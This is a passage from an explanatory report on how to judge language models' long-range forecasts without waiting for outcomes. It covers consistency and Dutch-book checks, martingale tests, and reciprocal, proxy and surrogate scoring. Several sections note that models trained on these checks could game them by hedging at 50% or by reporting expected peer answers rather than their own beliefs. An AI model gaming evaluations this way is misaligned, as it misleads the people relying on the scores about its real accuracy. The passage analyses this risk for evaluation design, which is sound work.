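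A newer study, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), found an even closer link. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The models gave probabilities for 14 events, such as a rise of less than one standard deviation. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee from all 14 forecasts together, rather than testing selected rules one at a time. In one unusually inconsistent case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a bettor could guarantee about 1.1 cents per dollar.

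Andrews and Sarkar ranked the models by consistency and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Consistency separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did. Guaranteed profits varied by a factor of about 100, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in consistency and only 32 in accuracy.

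This is good evidence that consistency and accuracy go together, but the correlation may be inflated. Several of the models had knowledge cutoffs after the dates in the test, so their training data may have included what the stocks did, which could make their forecasts both accurate and consistent. The test also covered only forecasts made one day ahead.

### Checks on questions due by 2028

Consistency can be checked before outcomes are known, so Paleka and colleagues also built a benchmark of 3,000 checks on questions about the period up to the start of 2028. GPT-4o wrote the 900 underlying questions, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. When GPT-4o answered them in 2024 with written reasoning, it failed 49% of the negation checks, 66% of the conditional checks and 7% of the consequence checks.

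The benchmark contains no answers that a model could pick up by accident in training. A developer could still train a model to pass the checks, and Paleka and colleagues suggest that a future version should keep some questions secret. They describe the current version as a working prototype. It could become more informative in early 2028, when someone can grade the forecasts that models made in 2024 and see whether the more consistent models were also more accurate over three years. Until then, all the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions with much shorter time horizons.

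Results on the benchmark already show that training on short-range questions can make longer-range forecasts more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions, from news articles. They trained Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model on these and 2,000 Metaculus questions by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the outcomes and the model's probabilities, and didn't include consistency.

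After training, the model's average guaranteed profit on the 2028 checks fell by about 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026, and the noise-adjusted measure fell by 4%. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, but its results for the individual checks support the smaller figures.) Contradictions fell by 67% on the consequence check and by 75% on the limits for "P and Q". Results improved by 15% on the conditional check and by only 3% on the chain of conditionals, although these two checks had best predicted accuracy. Results on the negation check got 46% worse.

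The same training made the model more accurate on news questions from May to August 2025. Because this compares a model with an earlier version of itself, differences in general ability are less likely to distort the result than in a comparison between unrelated models. The result supports a modest link between overall consistency and accuracy, and gives another reason not to rely on negation alone. It can't show that the model's forecasts for 2028 became more accurate, because most of those questions are still open.

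### Why removing contradictions may not improve a forecast

Contradictory forecasts can't all be right, so removing the contradiction seems likely to make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program generated a related question, asked the model to forecast both, and replaced the original forecast with the bettor's consistent number. It could repeat this several times, starting each time from the corrected forecasts.

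On the news questions, GPT-4o-mini's Brier score was 0.185 before any correction. Four rounds of correcting against the negation cut negation contradictions by nearly 90%, but worsened the Brier score to 0.201 and more than doubled contradictions on the conditional check. Correcting against a paraphrase improved the score to 0.175, and one round of the expected evidence check improved it to 0.172. These gains may come from averaging more answers or considering more information, since both help anyway. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

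The reason is that the guaranteed profit applies to the whole set of questions, while the Brier score in this test covered only the original one. Suppose a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation, and the bettor changes these to 45% and 55%. The combined log score improves by 0.010 whether or not the event happens. But if it does happen, the log score on the original question gets worse by 0.107, which is offset only by a gain of 0.117 on the negation. If the original forecast was better than the one on the negation, correcting it this way can easily make it worse.

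*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent pair of forecasts is 45% and 45%. This correction improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse, and we can't tell from the two forecasts alone which is the case.

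Their results for GPT-5.1 on real questions show how little such a correction can gain. The model had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. A consistent forecaster would get the same score on both, so GPT-5.1 was evidently worse at forecasting the negations. If each original forecast were averaged with the one its negation implies, the new score would be the average of the two scores, 0.164, minus the variance between the forecasts, about 0.012, as in the earlier discussion of repeated runs. The result is 0.152, the same as for the original forecasts alone, because the benefit of averaging only offsets the worse forecasts on the negations.

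### Using the reasoning to decide between forecasts

Yuan and colleagues argue that correcting forecasts better requires looking at why they differ. For each question from ForecastBench, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write its negation, a list of alternatives exactly one of which must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 searched the news, forecast each of these separately and explained its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts and explanations for each set of related questions and revised each forecast.

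They trained this smaller model on earlier questions, giving roughly equal weight to a low Brier score, few contradictions and closeness to GPT-5.1's original forecasts. On 1,587 test questions published between May and July 2026, the revised forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, down 9.3% from 0.152. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the type.

The comparisons are more informative than the main result. In the table, negative numbers are improvements. The last column covers negations and sets of alternatives.

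| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, given ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
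| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent numbers removed every contradiction but improved accuracy by less than 3%, because this method treats every forecast as equally good. Without the reasoning, the trained model did about the same. Telling GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts made them perfectly consistent but less accurate.

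Yuan and colleagues present their method as a way to get both consistency and accuracy, and it does this better than the alternatives. But judging by the table, removing contradictions contributed little to the gain in accuracy. The model was just as accurate without any penalty for contradictions, and nearly as accurate when given ten runs of the same question and no related ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the gain seems to come from training on outcomes and reading the reasoning behind several forecasts. The simple average of ten runs wasn't significantly less accurate than the full method.

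Their results also help separate chance variation between runs from contradictions that persist across runs. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error on negations by 76%, so much of that error was chance, but it reduced the squared error on sets of alternatives by only 21%. In those sets, the total of GPT-5.1's probabilities was typically 47 points away from 100%, and more runs would do little to fix this. A person who asks separately about each possible range for the 2060 population may get probabilities that add up to far more or less than 100%.

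### How a poor forecaster can pass

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks without knowing anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues point out that it passes negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It also passes the and/or check, because each side adds up to 100%. It fails the conditional check, the chain of conditionals and the rule that splits "P or Q" into P and "Q without P". On the conditional check, the probability of both events happening should be 25% (50% times 50%), but the forecaster gives 50%, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.069.

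The three checks it fails are also the three that best tracked accuracy on the news questions. This may be partly chance, and one of the three did poorly on the platform questions. But a check is plausibly more informative when a forecaster can't pass it by hedging, so a tester with time for only a few checks should start with the conditional ones.

Adding more checks catches the forecaster who always says 50%, but no number of them will catch everyone who is wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. That person's forecasts are all 0% or 100%, and they never contradict one another. A more realistic example is a program that simulates 10,000 possible futures with birth rates that are too high. If it takes every probability from that same set of futures, its forecasts will obey all the laws of probability, but its population forecasts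 will be too high.

Whether consistency predicts accuracy therefore depends on how the model became consistent. In the studies that found a link, the models hadn't been tuned to pass these particular checks, so their consistency was probably a side effect of knowing more or reasoning better. Rewarding a model for passing would favor easier ways to pass, such as hedging or calculating the second answer from the first. Paleka and colleagues warn of this problem, which is another example of Goodhart's law. The link already failed in their own corrections, which removed nearly all the negation contradictions while accuracy got worse.

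*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed rewarding forecasting models for consistency during training. This might well make their forecasts more useful for planning, because contradictory numbers are hard to act on. But once a developer has used consistency checks in training, a good result on them is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second program search for questions on which the model is likely to contradict itself. That would make the checks harder to game, though a model could pass all of them and still be inaccurate.

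### What passing shows about a 2060 forecast

Suppose the model gives a 55% chance of more than ten billion people in 2060 and, in a separate run, a 60% chance of ten billion or fewer. The second answer implies only a 40% chance of more than ten billion. The guaranteed profit is 0.023, more than twice the threshold for failing. The bettor's compromise would be 47%, but the user has no good reason to report that as the model's forecast before knowing why the answers differ. If the gap disappears after averaging ten runs of each question, it was mostly noise. If it remains, the wording is affecting the answer, and the user may find from the model's reasoning that it overlooked something important in one wording of the question, such as recent falls in African fertility.

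The user should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't calculate one answer from another, and should keep the rest of the prompt the same. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could increase contradictions tenfold. Relevant information had mixed effects. Adding a company's name and a news headline made the forecasts less consistent, while adding a summary of past returns made them more consistent. A result from a prompt containing only the question may therefore not hold when the model is also given twenty articles on demography.

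If the model passes, its forecast doesn't depend much on how the question is asked and is consistent with its answers to closely related questions. Many models fail even these checks. Passing is a modest reason to prefer the model over one that fails often, provided that neither was trained on the checks. We don't know how strong that reason is for a forecast thirty-three years ahead, because the studies that compared consistency with outcomes covered months at most.

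Passing the checks is almost no evidence that 55% is the right number. Another model that gives 45% to more than ten billion people and 55% to ten billion or fewer also passes the negation check. Both models could pass every other check too, with suitably different forecasts for fertility, mortality and war. The laws of probability also permit combinations that are hard to believe, such as a high chance of ten billion people alongside a forecast that birth rates will soon collapse everywhere. The next section discusses such combinations.

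## Do a model's forecasts fit together across subjects and over time?

A model's forecasts can obey every law of probability and still make no sense together. They can also change over the years in a direction the model should have anticipated. A tester can look for both faults without waiting for outcomes. On questions that resolved within months, AI systems whose forecasts fitted together better also tended to be more accurate, but nobody has shown this for forecasts decades ahead.

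### Lawful forecasts that make no sense together

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives an example of implausible forecasts that pass the logical checks in the previous section. Suppose a model gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. The pair passes because Austria is one of the countries covered by the first question and 7% is below 8%. But together the forecasts imply an 88% chance (7 divided by 8) that if Russia invades any of these countries, Austria will be among them, though it doesn't border Russia. A sensible fix would raise the first number a little and lower the second a lot.

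Similar arithmetic can reveal a bad combination of forecasts about 2060. Suppose a model gives a 55% chance that the world will have more than ten billion people that year, and a 60% chance that women worldwide will average only one child each by 2035. These add up to 115%, so the chance of both must be at least 15%. That implies at least a 25% chance (15 divided by 60) of more than ten billion people even if births fall that low, which is far too high. The forecasts don't break the laws of probability, so spotting the mistake takes some knowledge of demography.

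Models also break the laws of probability more often when questions link several subjects. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks separately and then about their joint movements. Adding the joint questions raised the profit that a bettor could guarantee by 0.0024 per dollar staked, more than the total of 0.0021 they had found for questions about a single stock.

In 1966, according to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at RAND built cross-impact matrices, grids that show how each future event would change the probability of the others. Experts had to fill in the grids by hand, and a grid for 30 events has 870 entries. A language model can fill one in quickly. A user could ask the model how likely the world population is to reach ten billion given each of ten other events, and look for clearly implausible answers.

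### How much repair do the forecasts need?

In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, used this kind of repair to score agents, which here means language models that search the web and work through a question in many steps. A reviewing model reads an agent's forecasts on related questions, looks for the assumptions behind them and changes the forecasts that don't fit. The score is the average size of its changes across all questions, in percentage points, and lower is better. If the reviewer changed the Russian forecasts to 9% and 1%, the changes would total 7 points over two questions, for a score of 3.5.

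FutureSearch tested the measure on BTF-3, its pastcasting benchmark of 1,907 resolved questions, which agents answer by searching a frozen copy of the web. The reviewer worked through the forecasts in date order so that it couldn't use later ones to repair earlier ones. Nine agents all answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions, and the rank correlation between their consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate and needed the least repair, 0.96 points per question, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate and needed the most, 2.04 points.

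With only nine agents, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. The agents weren't independent either, since several used the same model with different settings or software. FutureSearch also points out that consistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while Brier scores separated only 22. This shows that the measure is precise, but not that it measures forecasting skill, since even the average length of the agents' answers might separate all 36 pairs.

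The repairs made the forecasts slightly more accurate. All nine Brier scores improved, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. On the forecasts the reviewer changed, the average gain was 0.0048. Agents that needed more repair generally gained more. When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts, accuracy fell. FutureSearch's reviewer may have avoided this by leaving most forecasts unchanged, because most questions had no related ones.

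The measure's biggest weakness is that the reviewer is itself a language model. It may be a good forecaster that moves every forecast slightly towards its own. Accurate agents' forecasts would then need less revision, and the least accurate agents' forecasts would improve the most, even if consistency had nothing to do with accuracy. FutureSearch's results fit this explanation as well as they fit FutureSearch's own. A tester could compare the two by having the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing any related ones. If those revisions helped just as much, the fit between forecasts wouldn't be the reason for the improvement.

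The study also has smaller problems. In eight cases the reviewer settled on one number in its reasoning but recorded another, usually just the first digit of the intended number, and FutureSearch had to correct the entries. Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch looked for leaked answers in several ways and found none, but still calls that agent's result provisional. The measure also doesn't detect a forecaster who always says 50%, so it works only if the individual forecasts are already reasonable.

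FutureSearch's product applies this repair step by default, according to its *World Modeling*, so FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result. Epoch AI, an independent research group, lists scores for the benchmark on its *BTF-3* page, but it takes them from FutureSearch, so the page doesn't confirm them.

### Does the measure work at any distance?

FutureSearch argues that consistency is as suitable a measure for 30-year questions as for 30-day ones. It wouldn't trust any single number for a decade ahead, but it calls consistency the best available signal for choosing between agents when their forecasts look too far ahead for anyone to grade in time.

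The calculation needs no outcomes, but FutureSearch observed its link with accuracy on questions that resolved within weeks or months. Even over that range, distance can affect which system is more accurate. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8 in two software setups. They did equally well on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days the Brier score was 0.145 in one and 0.154 in the other.

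FutureSearch mainly argues that it is hard to be consistently wrong, because forecasts that each look reasonable would all have to err in the same direction. This is fairly convincing for forecasts about next month, because recent facts limit each one separately. For 2060, a single bad assumption, such as the high birth rates in the previous section's simulated futures, is enough to make all the forecasts err in the same direction.

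The reviewer may share the same assumption, and reviewers may disagree about what needs correcting. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models gave estimates close to human experts' at short horizons. At longer horizons, the panels' estimates diverged from the experts' and varied more within each panel. Most people can see that Austria is an unlikely target, but it is much harder to tell which forecasts about 2060 are inconsistent with each other.

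### What a series of dates implies

Forecasts of one event by several dates should also fit together. Suppose a model gives an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2030, 40% by the end of 2050 and 45% by the end of 2100. These numbers never fall, so they are consistent with the laws of probability. The yearly risk they imply can be calculated from the chance that the event still hasn't happened, which is 90% at the end of 2030 and 60% at the end of 2050. If the risk is the same in each of those twenty years, the chance of getting through one year without the event is the twentieth root of 60/90, or about 0.98, so the yearly risk is about 2%.

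| Years | Not yet happened, start | Not yet happened, end | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2030 | 100% | 90% | 2.6% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 90% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 60% | 55% | 0.17% |

After 2050 the yearly risk falls from 2% to less than 0.2%. If it stayed at 2%, the chance by 2100 would be 78% instead of 45%.

Whether the drop makes sense depends on the event. If the event is the use of a nuclear weapon in war, the model should be able to explain why the second half of the century would be so much safer. If it is an invention, such as commercial fusion power, the drop may be reasonable, because each year without success is evidence that the invention will never work. Someone who thinks there is a 55% chance that the invention is impossible, and otherwise an 8% chance of success each year, would forecast 13%, 39% and 45%, which are close to the model's numbers.

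A user can test the explanation by asking, in a new conversation, how likely the event is by 2100 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2050. The model's dates imply about 8% (5 of the remaining 60 percentage points). An answer of 35% would contradict those dates, because it would put the overall chance by 2100 at 61%.

### Why the direction of a change should be unpredictable

The same reasoning applies to a model's forecasts at different times. If it gives 55% today but predicts that it will give 60% next year, it should give 60% now. It can predict that its forecast will change, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

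Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that successive forecasts of the same event can be calibrated, given all the earlier ones, only if they form a martingale. Forecasts that form a martingale are calibrated only if the last one is also calibrated. A model that forecasts 55% every year until 2059 therefore passes the martingale test, whatever the right probability is.

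Their result also covers complete probability distributions, such as a forecast of the 2060 population that gives a probability to every possible value. A tester can draw a value at random from next year's distribution and find its percentile in this year's. Over many questions, those percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The test uses the later forecast in place of an outcome, so the tester doesn't have to wait until 2060.

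For probabilities of single events, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a regression:

change in forecast = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × starting forecast + error.

The slope *β*₁ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a rational forecaster. If it is positive, forecasts that start higher tend to rise more, or fall less, than those that start lower, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.04, a forecast that starts at 80% gains 2.4 points more on average than one that starts at 20%.

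He and colleagues measured how six models' views changed as they reasoned about forecasting questions, matters of opinion and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the view expressed at each step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, including all 18 on forecasting questions, where it averaged 0.037. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

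On forecasting questions, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the setups did slightly better than that when the Martingale Score was zero and slightly worse when it was 0.04. So the models showed almost no forecasting skill, and they are now several generations old. The study also looked at how models responded to their own reasoning rather than to new outside evidence, and the response to new evidence matters more for a forecast that someone updates every year.

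Studies disagree about whether models overreact or underreact to new evidence. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose laboratory experiments and learn from the results, and all five overreacted to new data. But Yuan, Ding and Vlachos found that small, older models changed their forecasts much less than human forecasters did after a news item. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and the task, so a tester can't assume it in advance.

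### How far a forecast should move

Another test concerns the size of the changes. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty of a forecast *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They show that a rational forecaster's expected squared movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For one change, from *p* to *p*′, the difference between the two is

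(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

A rational forecaster expects *p*′ to equal *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same is true of any number of changes added together.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total squared movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast falls to 0%, for a squared movement of 1/16. The average squared movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

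Suppose a model's forecast for 2060 alternates between 20% and 30% from one year to the next. Each change has a squared size of 0.01. At 20% the uncertainty is 0.16, so a rational forecaster would expect a total movement of 0.16 between now and the outcome. The changes reach that total in 16 years. After 32 years the total is 0.32, twice the expected amount, and the forecast is back at 20%, as uncertain as it was at the start.

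One such series doesn't prove that the model is irrational, because the rule concerns averages. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, the series would need about 218 of these swings before a rational forecaster had less than a 5% chance of moving so much. Testing many questions together can reveal the problem much sooner. Augenblick and Rabin studied 3,408 people who forecast geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This is a reason not to treat human updates as the ideal. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos did so, but they used the average of a crowd, which may be steadier than its members.

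The test mainly detects forecasts that tend to drift towards 50% or away from it. When a forecast is at 50%, the right-hand side of the formula is zero wherever the forecast goes next. At 55%, the right-hand side is a tenth of the change in the forecast, so the test reveals very little about our forecast of ten billion people. It works better on forecasts closer to 0% or 100%.

### Asking about 2060 every year

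A tester could apply both tests to long-range forecasts by asking a model several hundred questions about 2060, first in 2027 and then every year after, with access to the latest news each time. The regression would show whether the changes were predictable from the starting forecasts, and the movement test would show whether they were too large or too small. Neither test requires any question to resolve, so the tester could find a persistent fault by the early 2030s.

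The number of questions needed depends on how much the forecasts change. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total squared movement of at least 3 before using their standard significance test. If forecasts typically change by 10 percentage points a year, 300 questions would produce that much movement in one year. If they change by 3 points, it would take about 3,300 questions. Even with enough questions, several years of data are better than one, because a single event such as a pandemic could move hundreds of forecasts in the same direction.

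Random variation between runs can ruin both tests. If it has a standard deviation of 5 points, it adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the squared movement of each forecast every year, more than five times what a real change of 3 points adds. It also makes the slope negative, because a forecast that happens to be too high one year will probably be lower the next. If the underlying forecasts vary across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, noise alone gives a slope of about −0.038, which is enough to hide the average entrenchment that He and colleagues found on forecasting questions.

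Averaging 25 runs of each question would cut the extra movement to 0.0002. Akke and colleagues also suggest correcting the slope by using the forecast from one round earlier as a stand-in for the starting forecast, because the noise in the two is unrelated. In a simulation of a perfectly rational forecaster with noisy answers, this changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002.

A change of model is harder to correct for. If the 2027 model gives a probability of 55% and its 2028 replacement gives 45%, the difference may have nothing to do with the year's news. The tester could run both models on the same day with the same news and exclude the gap between their forecasts from the measured change. Using one open-weight model for the whole test avoids this problem, but the results may not apply to newer models.

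The system shouldn't have access to its earlier answers either. FutureSearch's documentation warns that its repair step pulls forecasts from later runs of a question towards those from earlier runs, and recommends turning the step off for repeated questions. Leaving it on would make the forecasts steadier than they would be if the model worked each one out afresh.

A tester who doesn't want to wait could give one model a series of news archives, all beginning after its training data ends and each ending a month later than the last. The model could then make a year of monthly forecasts about 2060 in a day, and it would stay the same throughout. But twelve months of news may barely change a forecast for 2060, so this quick version would need a great many questions.

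## Can a forecast be graded against other forecasts?

A tester can grade a forecast against other forecasts, and on questions that resolve within weeks or months, these grades come close to those based on real outcomes. The method also works on unresolvable questions. Its weakness is that forecasters who share a mistake get good grades when compared with one another, and language models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes.

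### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, an organizer splits people with good forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's prize depends on how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. Karger and colleagues designed the method for questions that no outcome can settle, such as how many lives a mask mandate would save. It would also suit the question about human extinction by 2100 because, unlike the Brier score, it doesn't reward a forecast of zero on that question.

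To win the prize, a forecaster has to predict what the other team will report. If they expect the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly, their own best estimate is usually their best guess at the other team's median. But forecasters can also settle on answers that took little or no research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, only 500 million is stable. The method therefore needs at least some forecasters with a reputation for care.

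A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't, perhaps from an untranslated article, also has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5% (0.9^50). Fifty copies of one language model wouldn't give the same protection, because they would tend to run similar searches and miss the same article.

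### Two tests during the pandemic

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly divided the participants into three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the participants whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, the winners were chosen by lottery, so accuracy didn't affect who won. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean. Lower is better.

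| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best estimates, the reciprocal group did about as well as the group given prizes for matching outcomes (p = 0.40) and clearly better than the lottery group (p = 0.001). Across all five percentiles, it did slightly worse than the outcome group (p = 0.03), so the method may suit single estimates better than ranges. The result is encouraging, but the forecasts the reciprocal group was trying to match were more accurate than its own. No panel of people or models has a comparable record on questions thirty years ahead.

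In the second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted any of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly by expected lives saved, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Their favourite was a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to save over 40,000 lives in 2020. Later research supports some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gives less support to the stay-at-home order, which the teams considered the best single policy.

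Nobody can check the policy effects directly, but the total number of deaths is known. The forecasters' combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and just under 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The teams never spoke to each other, but they drew on published epidemiological models and news stories, so both could easily make the same mistake, which makes their close agreement on the policies weaker evidence than it looks.

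### Putting a combined forecast in place of the outcome

A proxy score uses an ordinary scoring rule but replaces the outcome with other forecasters' combined forecast. The reason for trusting the combination, as Himmelstein (2021) notes, is that an average of many people's forecasts tends to be more accurate than the individual forecasts in it. If a forecaster reports *p* and the combined forecast is *c*, the proxy version of the Brier score is (*p* − *c*)². Before seeing *c*, the forecaster expects it to average some value *m*, so the expected score is

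(*p* − *m*)² + the variance of *c*.

The best report is therefore *m*. Honest reporting gets the best score if forecasters expect the others to be right on average, because *m* then equals their own belief. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance but expects the others' forecasts to average 70% gets the best score by reporting 70%. A model that has no information about the score has no reason to do this, but a developer who trained a model on proxy scores would teach it to.

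Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%. The odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4 to 1, and their natural logarithms, the log-odds, are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The log-odds average 0.88, which converts back to a probability of 71%. Multiplying that average by 1.5 gives 1.32, or 79%. This multiplication is called extremizing because it moves the combined forecast away from 50%. The table scores each model against the 79%, then against a combined forecast that leaves out the model's own forecast, because including it moves the target closer to the model being scored.

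| Forecast | Proxy score, all three combined | Proxy score, other two combined |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| 70% | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 80% | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

Extremizing, or moving a combined forecast further from 50%, makes sense if the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a separate clue that makes the event twice as likely as not. Each reports 67%, but together the clues give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, which is also the result of doubling the average log-odds. If both people found the same clue, the right forecast is 67%, and doubling counts the clue twice. The right multiplier therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which a tester can estimate from past questions but not from forecasts about 2060.

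Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, applied this approach to existing sets of language models' forecasts, scoring each model against an extremized combination of the others' forecasts. The proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores and predicted the models' future performance almost as well as past Brier scores did. Combining forecasts by averaging their log-odds and then extremizing gave consistently strong correlations, while simple means and medians could do badly.

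Proxy scores also varied much less over time than Brier scores, because they don't depend on how each event turns out. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one model says 70% while another says 80%. The first model's Brier score is 0.01 better on average, but on any one question it is either 0.05 worse or 0.15 better, depending on the outcome. It would take over 300 independent questions to distinguish that difference from chance. Scoring both models against a combined forecast close to 70% would reveal the difference on the first question, which makes proxy scores attractive for comparing new models quickly. But this works only if the combined forecast is close to 70%, and the proxy scores can't show whether it is.

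### Correcting a stand-in that is sometimes wrong

A surrogate score allows for errors in whatever replaces the outcome. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start with a yes-or-no stand-in whose error rates are known. Suppose it is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 70% would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. The surrogate score is

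(0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.6 = −0.04 if the stand-in is "yes", and

(0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.6 = 0.62 if it is "no".

If the event happens, the stand-in is "yes" 80% of the time, and the average surrogate score is 0.09, the same as the true Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, the average is 0.49, also the same as the true Brier score. The tester therefore gets the right score on average without seeing the outcome, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, for the same reason as with the ordinary Brier score.

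The error rates have to be estimated in practice. Liu and Chen do this using forecasters' answers to many questions and one fact about the whole set, such as whether "yes" or "no" is the more common outcome. They then use another forecaster's answer as the stand-in. On data from a human forecasting competition, the resulting scores were close to the true Brier scores.

The estimate depends on the forecasters' errors being independent once the outcome is fixed. If two forecasters each lean the wrong way on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they share many of their errors, they might agree 90% of the time. A tester who assumed independence would conclude that each was wrong only about 5% of the time, and would trust the stand-in far too much.

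A self-resolving market, a design Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed in 2023, uses its own last forecast as a stand-in for the outcome. Traders report probabilities one after another, each seeing the earlier reports, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each report. When it closes, it pays nearly all the earlier traders according to how well their forecasts match the last one. The argument for honesty relies on the martingale property from the previous section. If the last trader is honest and has all the information in the earlier reports, an earlier trader should expect the final forecast to equal their own belief on average, so that belief is the best thing to report.

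The design depends on later traders knowing more than earlier ones. In a market about 2060 that closes next month, the last trader will have read everyone else's forecasts but will have learned almost nothing new about the decades in between. Such a market can combine what traders already know, but it can't correct a mistaken belief they all share.

### Peer prediction among language models

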